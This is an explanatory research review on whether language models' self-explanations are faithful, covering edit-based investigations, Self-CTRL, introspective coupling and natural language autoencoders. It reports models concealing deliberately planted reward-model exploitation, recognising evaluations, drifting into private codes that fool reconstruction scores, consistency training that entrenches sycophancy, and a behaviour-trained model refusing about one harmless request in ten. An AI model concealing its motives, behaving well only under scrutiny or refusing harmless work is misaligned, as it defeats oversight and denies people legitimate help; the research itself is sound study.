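In one investigation, an agent examined how Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) can return any integer from 2 to 11. Gemma put the upper limit at about 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Naming them "upper" and "lower" gave an error rate of 57%. Removing the surrounding code made no real difference, and the error rate was still 73% when a comment explained what the parameters did. The agent concluded that Gemma had followed the range suggested by the names instead of the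 arithmetic.

Repeating each prompt matters because answers also change by chance. Hase and Potts found that two random responses from gpt-oss-120b to the same cue-free question disagreed 4% of the time. CHIVE counts an edit as effective if it moves the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and ineffective if it moves it by 15 or less. Karvonen and colleagues discard the cases in between.

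They turn the measured outcomes into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. They don't treat the agent's written conclusions as correct explanations, since these may be partly wrong or leave out important causes. The false claims are plausible too, because they come from edits that the agent had thought worth trying. Further filters remove claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results that didn't recur. For Gemma, applying these filters and balancing true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294, but the main findings held without these steps.

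A CHIVE investigation costs about one to two dollars in Opus model fees, and the 28,330 cheaper investigations used for training cost about $26,000 in total. A developer can afford this, but each example costs far more than one made by adding a professor's opinion to a multiple-choice question.

### No benefit from three activation-reading tools

Karvonen and colleagues first used the claims to test three tools that describe a model's activations: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. A predictor read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either unaided or with up to five calls to one of the tools. The table gives the results for Gemma as AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

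| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues also found no improvement when they used Qwen3-8B as the explained model, when they allowed more tool calls, or after an overnight run in which another model tried to improve the prompts and settings.

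The descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Of 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link for 3. Its output also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, so Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

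In one case Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of its activations repeatedly referred to famous streamers, a category that includes xqc. The predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had pointed out that "xqc" appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

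Similar tools have helped auditors find behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues think this is easier because a trained-in quirk tends to show up as a concept that isn't in the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour usually is. Their result doesn't cover tools that alter activations, which they excluded because altering the model comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to forecast.

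### Predicting an edit's effect compared with writing an explanation

Karvonen and colleagues also used these investigations as training data. They trained Qwen3-8B on investigations run by Opus, and Qwen3.5-397B on investigations it had run on itself. In one version, the model saw its own conversation and a claim about an edit, and answered yes or no. In the other, it had to explain its behaviour by reproducing the investigating agent's report, including the causes, the edits that supported them and the hypotheses that failed.

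Training on yes/no predictions generalized. On new investigations, including some based on simulated safety audits unlike the training conversations, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. They also improved on planted cues, which the training hadn't targeted. The error rates that Karvonen and colleagues report for these cues give the following G-means:

| Model and cue | Recall after training | Specificity after training | G-mean before | G-mean after | Opus 4.8 |
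|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, user's opinion | 82% | 91% | 0% | 86% | 77% |
| 8B, MMLU cues | 83% | 47% | 10% | 62% | 82% |
| 397B, user's opinion | 11% | 100% | 0% | 33% | 56% |
| 397B, MMLU cues | 45% | 99% | 43% | 67% | 78% |

Before training, when asked whether a cue had mattered, the small model almost always answered yes and the large model seldom did. Both improved with training, but the large model still answered no in most cases where a user's opinion had influenced it. Its AUROC was better than these answers suggest, so it could rank the cases reasonably well, but its threshold for answering yes was too high.

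Training on written explanations had a much smaller effect. The small model's explanations attributed the answer to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had decided it and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. The large model learned to distinguish such cases somewhat, and its accuracy at attributing answers to cues rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above Opus's 64%.

On new investigations, five simulators tried to predict the effects of edits with and without the trained models' explanations. The explanations helped the weaker simulators and misled the stronger ones. They contained specific, confident predictions about the effects of edits, and many of these predictions were false. Relying on them does less harm to a weak simulator, which already predicts badly from the conversation alone, than to a strong one, which can replace a correct prediction with a false one. A developer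 who tested such an explainer only with a weak simulator would conclude that it worked.

A yes/no question supplies the possible cause, while a model writing an explanation has to find it among everything in the conversation. Only the yes/no labels consisted entirely of measured outcomes. The explanations that the models learned to imitate were the agent's reports, and nobody ran the edits that the trained models proposed. The poor result is therefore evidence against imitating well-researched explanations, but it doesn't show whether rewarding new explanations for correct predictions would work better.

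Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no prediction has little practical use by itself, because anyone who can name an edit and has access to the model can test its effect directly. An explanation would be more valuable because it could point to a cause nobody had thought to test.

### How explainers can score well without the reasons

The easiest way for a model to do well on cue-based training is to learn to recognize cues, such as an answer suggested by a professor, a tick or an answer key. It can get better at spotting these cues and reporting whether it followed them without getting better at reporting anything else. The lack of transfer from cues to general edits suggests that this is much of what happened in Hase and Potts's experiments. High scores on unseen cues don't rule this out when those cues are also answers suggested by an unusual source.

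The reward also depends only on what the explanation says about the edit. In the running example, an explainer could correctly cite the suggestion as the reason for 30 answers and invent plausible reasons for the other 70. Its G-mean would be 100%, the same as the honest explainer's, because removing the suggestion doesn't test the invented reasons.

An explainer can also score well by naming too many words. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* tests explanations that list important words. It blanks out the listed words and checks whether the answer changes. An explainer that listed most of the sentence would usually pass, so the main tests count only explanations that name a single word. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on the words that most influenced its answers raised the pass rate from 14% to 26% on a sentiment task.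 The training examples passed only 30% of the time, since removing one word usually isn't enough to change the answer. A strict length limit therefore fails many explanations that may be true.

Edits can also miss the real cause. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, and it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. In its chain of thought, it cited the show's popularity as the reason. When CHIVE's agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Replacing it with an obscure show in the same position would have tested the stated reason but not shown that position mattered. A reward based on such edits would never penalize the explainer for failing to mention position.

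Two causes can also mask each other. If a prompt contains a professor's opinion and an answer key, and either alone would lead the model to the same answer, removing only one changes nothing. A scorer that removes them one at a time would wrongly reject an explanation that cites either one. To detect their effect, the scorer would have to remove both together, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of possible causes.

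### Predicting effects without describing the process

Some would object that even perfect predictions about edits would not explain how the model reached its answer. Suppose two models both switch to option B when a professor recommends it. One gives weight to academic authority, and the other copies any option that someone names before the question. The explanation "The professor's opinion decided it" predicts the effect of removing the opinion equally well for both models. Attributing the same recommendation to a ouija board would help distinguish them. Further edits rule out more of the wrong explanations, but no finite set of edits rules out all of them.

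Karvonen and colleagues accept this limit and define an explanation as a testable claim about behaviour, not about internal computation. Their results give little reason to think the trained models were introspecting. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen's behaviour, and Llama predicted Qwen's responses to edited inputs as well as Qwen did. The same held when both models were trained on Llama's behaviour. A model can evidently learn to predict its own behaviour the way an outsider would.

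Guo and colleagues, however, found some evidence that explanations trained this way depend on some of the same internal activity as the answers. They trained models to state whether removing a suggested answer from the prompt would change their own answer, and added a second term to the loss to keep the models' behaviour from drifting far. They then copied activations from one prompt into another at many points in the network and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects were strongly correlated (0.89), compared with 0.527 for a model trained without the second term. But each model learned only one narrow task of this kind, and an explanation can share internal activity with the answer without describing that activity accurately.

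How much the objection matters depends on what someone wants to know. A regulator who asks whether postcode affects lending decisions is asking about an effect, so an explanation that correctly predicts the effect answers the question, regardless of the computation that produced it. A developer may instead want to know whether a model behaved well because it recognized a test. Karvonen and colleagues cite this as a question with no clean edit, because changing the prompt enough that the model no longer suspected a test would change much else too. Without a clean edit, there is no measured outcome to train the explainer on, and its success on questions with measured outcomes is only indirect evidence that it can be trusted on this one.

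## Deciding whether the explanation or the behaviour may change

When a model explains its own answers, training can make the two agree by changing either the explanations or the answers. In the running example, the silent explainer never mentions the suggested answers, so a simulator correctly predicts only 70 of the 100 answers that the model gives without the suggestions. Training could teach the model to admit the suggestion's influence on the other 30 questions. It could also teach the model to ignore suggestions, and then the unchanged explanations would lead to 100 correct predictions.

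In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) call changing the explanation to match the behaviour "self-description" and changing the behaviour to match the explanation "self-alignment". A developer chooses between them by deciding which outputs training may alter. If a separate model writes the explanations, freezing the explained model ensures that only the explanations change. If a model explains itself, training it only on explanations can still change its behaviour, because the same weights produce both.

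When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of how a hint affected its multiple-choice answers, the answers themselves changed. During training, the share of questions on which the model still gave its original answers, both with and without the hint, fell to about 54%. A penalty for changing its answers kept that share at about 86%. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning models on records of their behaviour changed that behaviour and brought only narrow gains in self-description.

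### Telling which one moved

The simplest check is to keep a copy of the model from before training and score each set of explanations against both versions. In the running example, the simulator's correct predictions about removing the suggestions would be:

| Explanations | Original model | Model that has learned to ignore suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Never mention the suggestion | 70 | 100 |
| Blame the suggestion for the 30 answers it originally decided | 100 | 70 |

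The new explanations describe the original model well if training improved the explanations, but they still score 70 on that model if training changed the behaviour. The G-mean can't be calculated in the right-hand column, because the suggestion no longer decides any answers and recall is undefined. A developer should also report how often the suggestion changes the answer, both before and after training.

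The no-explanation baseline is another check. If a simulator that never reads the explanations improves as much as one that does, the behaviour has become easier to guess. This is how Hase and Potts could tell that their gains on everyday moral judgements and law questions came from changes in the answers.

As a stricter check, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen to explain the behaviour of the model they had already trained. The fresh copy was right 78.5% of the time, the same as the trained model's score on its own original behaviour, so the new behaviour was no easier to learn. The trained model was right about 88% of the time on its own current behaviour.

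### Self-CTRL and its two kinds of update

Pres and colleagues built the choice into their training method, Self-CTRL. The model answers a question q about how it behaves, which gives an explanation e, and separately responds to an ordinary request x, which gives a behaviour y. It sees neither output while producing the other. A scoring function φ measures how well they fit, and training lowers this loss:

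loss = −λ · E[ log p(y | x) · φ(e, y) ] − (1 − λ) · E[ log p(e | q) · φ(e, y) ]

The first term makes a behaviour more probable when it fits the explanation, and the second makes an explanation more probable when it fits the behaviour. The weight λ divides the updates between the two terms. A value of 0 trains only explanations, 1 trains only behaviour, and 0.5 trains both. At each step the model samples several explanations and several behaviours. φ scores each explanation against the model's most likely behaviour, and each behaviour against the model's most likely explanation.

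The first experiment used imaginary coins, because a stated probability can be scored exactly. Pres and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B to produce sequences of 100 flips for each of 100 named coins, whose chances of heads ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. For 50 coins, they also taught it to write a short program stating the chance of heads. For the other 50, the model saw only flips, and it could imitate those coins but could not state their biases.

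They then trained explanations on 40 of the flips-only coins and held out the other 10. The score was the average log-probability of the model's own flips under the bias it stated:

φ = [ h · log p + t · log(1 − p) ] / (h + t)

Here h and t count heads and tails, and p is the stated chance of heads. For a sequence with 70 heads, stating 0.7 scores −0.61. Hedging with 0.5 lowers the score to −0.69, and exaggerating to 0.9 lowers it to −0.76. An extra term in the loss kept the flips themselves from changing.

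Pres and colleagues measured how well the model's stated biases matched its own flips using R², which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for stating the average bias for every coin, and negative for anything worse. R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on the 40 training coins and from 0.24 to 0.64 on the 10 held-out ones. A comparison model that had learned the true biases of all 90 other coins reached 0.62 on the held-out coins. Ten coins are too few to distinguish 0.64 from 0.62, but the model did learn to report biases it had never been told, for coins outside this training, while the behaviour it reported on was held fixed.

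### Training refusal rules

The second experiment replaced coins with safety rules. Without consistency training, models' behaviour often doesn't match the safety rules they state. Mittal (*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, 2026) asked four models for their rules on 45 kinds of harmful request, then tested whether the models followed them. Llama-3.3-70B claimed to refuse without exception in 36 of the categories, and its behaviour matched its rules only 24.5% of the time.

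Pres and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B what it would and would not generate for a category of requests, and under what conditions. They trained it on 756 requests, with copies of the same Llama model judging whether each response complied with the stated rule. The three values of λ gave these results:

| | Untrained | Explanations only | Both | Behaviour only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, among requests the rule forbids | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
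| Simulatability gain (NSG) | −9% | 81% | 66% | −29% |
| Failures on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests | 15% | below 15% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1–3% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

For the first row, Gemini 2.5 Flash read each model's rule and wrote requests that the rule clearly forbade, and Pres and colleagues counted how many the model refused. The rise from 36% to 92% is partly due to a change in the requests, because different rules lead to different requests. In one example, a user asks the model to read applicants' personal statements and point out minority candidates who might struggle with a university's traditional values. Before explanation training, the model had a rule against promoting discrimination but offered to help anyway. After training it still offered to help, but its rule for this category now forbade instructions for suicide, recipes for explosives and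 the addresses of public figures. Almost any model would refuse requests written from the new rule.

The simulatability gain is better evidence, because it was measured on the same 400 borderline requests for every model. Gemini predicted whether the model would refuse, with and without the rule, and the gain is the share of Gemini's errors that the rule removed. Explanation training clearly made the rules more informative. Some of that information may have been that the model rarely refuses, so a repeat of the test should include a predictor that always answers "comply".

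Behaviour training made the model much safer but did not make its rules more useful. Without the rule, Gemini was right about the untrained model 73.0% of the time and about the behaviour-trained model 78.5% of the time. Together with the gains in the table, these baselines imply that with the rule it was right about 71% of the time before training and 72% after. The rules still misled it slightly, and this looked worse after training because its unaided guesses had improved. Pres and colleagues suggest that the untrained rules were too vague to push behaviour in any particular direction, so it moved towards what anyone would expect of a cautious assistant. Consistent with this, a comparison model trained with a judge that saw no stated rule did slightly better than the behaviour-trained model on the test in the table's first row.

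### Rules that agree with everything

Consistency is easy to achieve with nothing to show for it. In early versions of the refusal experiment, the model often drifted towards reporting the same principle, "be safe", for every kind of request. That may even be accurate under the model's own idea of safety, but nobody can use it to predict a refusal. A model could also claim to refuse everything and then do so. Pres and colleagues took several measures against these outcomes:

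- **Separate categories.** They merged overlapping principles into ten distinct categories, so that one general principle would not fit them all.
- **Structured questions.** The prompt demanded concrete, testable criteria for refusing and complying instead of an open-ended principle.
- **A jury.** Eight judges scored each pair. Four favoured a moral theory, such as maximizing well-being or upholding duties, and four rejected one. A loose rule should divide them and lower the average.
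- **A reward for engaging.** When behaviour could change, another judge penalized refusals that the stated rule did not call for. This alone can't stop a model whose rule is to refuse everything, so they also kept training it on ordinary helpful conversations.
- **Anchors.** When only one side was meant to change, a penalty limited drift on the other.

None of this works if all the test requests fall on one side of the rule. Suppose a model refuses to write working computer viruses but answers any other question about them. The table shows scores for three possible rules on 20 requests. For the first two columns, a judge sees the response and decides whether it complies with the rule. For the last column, a predictor forecasts the response from the rule, and the predictor and the model disagree about what is safe on 6 of the requests.

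| Stated rule | Judge, all 20 requests answered | Judge, 10 answered and 10 refused | Predictor, same 10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I won't write working viruses but will answer other questions" | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| "I help with questions about viruses when it is safe" | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| "I answer every request about viruses" | 20 | 10 | 10 |

When the model answers every request, the precise rule, the vague rule and the false rule all get full marks. Adding requests that the model refuses exposes the false rule. The vague rule still passes until someone has to predict the model's behaviour from it, because a judge can call both an answer and a refusal "safe".

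The jury in the experiment had this weakness. Mixed training led the model to refuse the request about minority applicants, though its rule for that category only ruled out graphic violence and similar material. Someone reading the rule would have expected the model to help, but the jury gave the rule and the refusal a perfect score because refusing did not break the rule. Pres and colleagues had first wanted jurors to estimate how likely each response was under the rule, but the estimates varied too little to train on, and the jurors tended to judge whether the response was good. They switched to having jurors judge compliance, which they consider their biggest limitation. Larger judges might make the original plan workable.

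Pres and colleagues had one-sided data with Qwen3-8B, which answered nearly every request in the training set. The jury was almost unanimous from the start, consistency scores began high, and the rules barely became more predictive. To fix this, they recommend adding requests near the boundary that draw out both refusals and answers, but they left that for later work.

Audits can reward vagueness too. Mittal leaves out categories where a model's policy is too vague to test, and reports their share separately. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 80%, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1, but that score excludes 13 of o4-mini's 45 categories. Counting those as failures would lower its score to 57%.

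### Explanations that follow the current behaviour

Even when a developer wants to change only the explanations and uses an anchor, the model's behaviour shifts somewhat during training, so explanations collected in advance describe the model as it was before training. Guo and colleagues found that the model's own explanations often shift with its behaviour, an effect they call introspective coupling.

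The models had to state how their answer would change without a cue: a hint in a multiple-choice question, an instruction that framed a personal story before a moral verdict, or a description of the user's role before a request the model might refuse. Training lowered this loss:

loss = −log p(e | q) + λ · KL( original answers ‖ current answers )

The KL term measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from their starting values, and λ here sets the strength of the anchor. Only cases where the original and current behaviour differ can show which of them the explanations describe. In those cases, the explanations described the current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral verdicts and 63% for refusals, although every label described the original behaviour.

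Labels from another model also worked, though less well. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour while anchoring Qwen's answers to its original ones. The two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of examples, yet Qwen's explanations matched its own current behaviour better than they matched Llama's or the original Qwen's. Their accuracy about Qwen's current behaviour was 69%, compared with 88% when the labels came from Qwen.

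Guo and colleagues stress that coupling requires the training explanations to stay similar enough to the model's behaviour as both change. It broke down under several conditions:

- **No anchor.** The explanations then matched the original behaviour better than the current one. Values of λ as small as 0.005 were enough to restore coupling.
- **Too many wrong labels.** When the researchers regenerated the labels at every step and made some of them wrong at random, coupling held with 30% wrong. With 40% wrong, accuracy collapsed for both the original and the current behaviour.
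- **Too small an update.** LoRA, a cheaper method that trains small add-on matrices, produced no coupling until the matrices were fairly large (rank 96 or more).
- **Too low a learning rate.** Coupling was absent at the lowest rate tested.

The 30–40% threshold doesn't hold in general, since the Llama labels disagreed with Qwen's more often than that and coupling survived. The experiment with random errors also used a learning rate five times higher, because at the usual rate even many wrong labels did little damage. Higher learning rates strengthened the effect even though they made the behaviour drift further from the labels. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this counts against similarity as the whole explanation.

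Like Self-CTRL, the method needs behaviour that varies. In the training data, a role description almost never turned an answer into a refusal, and the model never learned to report that effect.

Coupling is useful because developers usually keep training a model after it learns to explain itself. Guo and colleagues mixed explanation training on real questions with answer-only training on invented ones, such as which label a fictitious cataloguing scheme gives to a "sorvian crystal". For 90.5% of the invented questions it had trained on, the model correctly explained the hint's effect, although it had not seen an explanation for any of them. The model's explanations also continued to match its behaviour when the added training made it warmer in tone or more direct in its refusals. In every case, however, the question named the cue, so the model had to report the cue's effect but did not have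 to work out which cue was responsible.

### Gaming or a benefit

The lending model relies on postcodes, but its explanations cite income. Training it to behave as those explanations describe would make it stop using postcodes, which would help future applicants but not those it has already turned down. The explanations they received would still be false, because they describe the retrained model and not the one that made the decision. The lender could report the higher consistency score as a correction to its lending, but reporting it as evidence of honest explanations would be gaming the target.

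Letting behaviour change is easiest to justify when someone has chosen the rule on its merits. Behaviour training cut HarmBench failures from 15% to 0.5%, but it also made the model refuse roughly one harmless request in ten. Self-CTRL, however, takes its rules from the model, and φ does not favour good rules over bad ones. *Position* concedes that a model could become consistent by adopting a coherent but unsafe policy, such as behaving well only under scrutiny. Pres and colleagues add that this kind of training may discourage effective behaviour that is hard to put into words.

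Experiments with related methods show that consistency can strengthen a fault. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, took models that researchers had deliberately given bad habits and applied seven methods that make a model's outputs agree with one another. The methods generally reduced reward hacking but usually increased sycophancy, which fell in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method. Africa and Mani propose that pressure for agreement removes unstable faults and reinforces stable ones. They did not train behaviour to match stated rules, but a model with a stable habit of deferring to users could state that habit as its rule, and φ would then reward it for deferring.

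The order of training matters for the same reason. Training the explanations first, with the behaviour anchored, can reveal a habit the developer didn't know about, such as helping to screen out minority applicants. The developer can then write the rule the model should have followed, train the behaviour to fit it, and keep the original model so that people can still examine its past decisions. Training the behaviour first may remove the habit before anyone discovers it.

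## Scoring descriptions of a model's internal activity

No clean edit to the prompt can settle whether a model behaved well because it identified the prompt as a possible safety test, but developers can look for signs of this inside the model. Each layer of a language model produces an activation for every token of the text, and later layers use these activations to produce the answer. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, each activation is a list of 768 unlabeled numbers.

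Researchers have no known correct description of an activation to compare against, so they score descriptions indirectly. They can have a second model rebuild the activation from the text alone, or change the activation and check whether the output changes as the explainer predicted. Rebuilding needs no labels and works on any activation. Intervening gives better evidence of what caused an output, because an activation can contain a lot of information that the model never uses.

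### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues freeze the explained model and train two copies of it. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in a slot where the prompt would normally hold a word, and writes a description z of fewer than 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only z and has to output the original numbers. Training lowers this loss:

loss = E[ ‖h − r(z)‖² ]

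Here r(z) is the reconstructor's output, and ‖…‖² adds up the squared differences between the two lists. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. The researchers report the result as a share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / E[ ‖h − average activation‖² ]

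A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 is perfect recovery.

Before training, a copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. To get training started, the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. They then trained both copies on its answers, paired with the activations from the same points. This brought the variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

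The verbalizer begins by imitating one model's guesses about another model's thoughts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. But the loss alone doesn't require the description z to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the score went up.

### What the descriptions get right and wrong

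The descriptions can be very useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions of its activations referred to Russian long before any Russian appeared in the answer. This led the researchers to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

In another case, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. To test whether this plan affected the output, the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model then ended its line in "mouse" or "house". Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt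 one had no effect on the rhyme.

The descriptions also offer evidence about when a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs that the model recognized an evaluation on 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, these signs became less common or stayed the same on all eleven tests. So the descriptions seem to track something like suspicion, but these measurements don't show whether the suspicion changed what the model did.

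For a test with a known answer, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had deliberately misaligned. The model was trained on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. An AI auditor succeeded if it traced the model's odd habits to the shared motive of exploiting these biases. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12–15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

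That is a real gain on a hard task, but the conditions favoured it. The autoencoder started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already carried traces of the invented documents. The result also depended on the layer, since autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The motive was also planted, and Karvonen and colleagues found that activation-reading tools gave no uplift on natural behaviours.

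Many of the specific claims in the descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Further training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and confirming anything important by another method. However, they could check only claims about the input text, and the claims that matter most to an auditor are about what the model was doing with that text.

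The reconstructor is little help in telling true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the target itself is the problem. Recovering an activation shows that the text was sufficient to identify it, and a false description can do that too.

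### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims. The audit changes one claim in a description to a false alternative, leaves everything else alone, and rebuilds the activation again. It uses this score:

score = (similarity − floor) / (1 − floor)

Similarity is the cosine between the rebuilt and original activations, and the floor is the average similarity when the two come from different texts. If the score falls by more than 0.05 after the change, the reconstruction depended on the claim.

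Dingeto ran the audit on a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. Its descriptions scored 0.84, yet only about 2% of their 1,517 specific claims affected the score. Paraphrasing the descriptions lowered the score only to 0.75, while blanking out their content words lowered it to 0.04. The score mostly reflects their gist, so a verbalizer that gets the gist right can add almost any details without lowering its score.

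The 2% is a lower bound because the test has low sensitivity. In one control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The other 98% of claims were not necessarily false, since a true claim can also make no difference. Anyone repeating the audit should also check the edits, because one of the two models Dingeto tried as editors often rewrote the surrounding text along with the claim, which inflated the apparent dependence about sevenfold.

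Most of the missing details were probably never in the activation, since a probe (a simple linear model fitted directly to the activations) could recover few of them either. To study cases where the details are present, Dingeto trained small models on made-up stories with five details each. The audit takes the activation after the model has read the name, place and object, but before it reaches the activity or the ending. The table shows how far the score fell when Dingeto flipped each claim about one story. The last two columns come from a model trained with a repair explained below.

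| Detail | Truth | Standard training | Drop | After the repair | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 | Mia | 0.33 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 | forest | 0.32 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 | compass | 0.33 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 | juggle | 0.00 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 | acorn | 0.00 |

The standard description scored 0.94, although only the name was correct. The reconstructor relied most on three of the false claims, "market", "mirror" and "paint". The model hadn't reached the activity yet, so "paint" can't be a poor description of it. The verbalizer and reconstructor had evidently developed a private code in which the word conveyed something else. Private codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. In the details that carried them, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction was 30 to 80 percentage points higher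 than the share that were true.

Dingeto exposed the code by training a second reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's descriptions. With the new reconstructor, the share of coded claims that mattered dropped from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. If the new reconstructor had simply been worse, the true claims would have lost their effect too. Hase and colleagues warned of this kind of code when they trained an explainer and a simulator together. Jointly trained selectors similarly encode answers in their choice of features.

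Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden encoding in their own autoencoders. Shuffling the paragraphs of a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French reduced the variance explained only slightly. These checks are good at catching codes in word order or phrasing, but they could miss the kind Dingeto found. If "market" stands for a forest, its French translation "marché" may work just as well. However, Dingeto found these codes only in small models with a fixed vocabulary, and the released Qwen autoencoder seems to rely on gist instead. Nobody has yet shown such a code in an autoencoder for a frontier model.

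### Repairing the explained model

Two obvious repairs failed. In the first, Dingeto trained the explained model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions. This removed from the activations the details that the reconstructor had been missing, and even freshly fitted probes could no longer recover them, although the model still predicted text as well as before. The second repair rewarded the verbalizer for claims that affected the reconstruction. The reward rose because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units being scored. The separate claim-by-claim audit showed no improvement.

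The repair that worked, RECAP, also trains the explained model, but against facts about the text:

loss = error in predicting the next token + w · error in reading chosen facts from the activation

The second term, weighted by w, comes from simple linear readers trained alongside the model, so the model learns to keep the chosen facts where a linear reader can find them. In the made-up stories, new verbalizers trained on the repaired models stated these facts correctly almost every time, and none of the five runs produced private codes.

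The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, which had already trained on ordinary text. A new verbalizer's statements about the chosen words were true 44% of the time, up from 6% without the repair. A probe ranked a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the repair. When Dingeto rewrote true claims as false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the score barely changed, but a probe on the repaired model still detected most of the false claims.

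RECAP protects only the facts that developers choose in advance. They can't add it to a frozen model, so it can't help explain a model that is already deployed. Most of the benefit also disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the extra term. Finally, RECAP guarantees only that the activation stores a fact. In Dingeto's test, changing the activation hardly affected the model's behaviour, so the stored facts may have played almost no part in its output.

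### When a better reconstruction is less useful

Even without a private code, a rising reconstruction score can stop indicating that descriptions are becoming more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps and tested them throughout. Every test result improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions got worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a maths problem. The verbalizer may leave out such information to make room for details that help more with reconstruction.

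They also trained directly for truth, using a judge that rewarded claims the text supported and penalized claims it contradicted. Fifty steps of this at the end of training made the checkable claims considerably more accurate. But applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged, much as the refusal rules in Self-CTRL drifted towards "be safe".

A common objection is that a verbalizer might only be rewriting the text around the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses this objection and tests verbalizers on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word but never say it. The descriptions named the word at 14–27% of positions, although the verbalizers had not been trained on the fine-tuned models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026)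 recovered the secret word for most of its test models by describing the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations. A verbalizer can't copy a word that never occurs in the text, but it might still guess the word from the hints.

Bazzani and Mossing have better evidence on this point. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. The model was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays. The activations evidently held information that the model couldn't report when asked directly.

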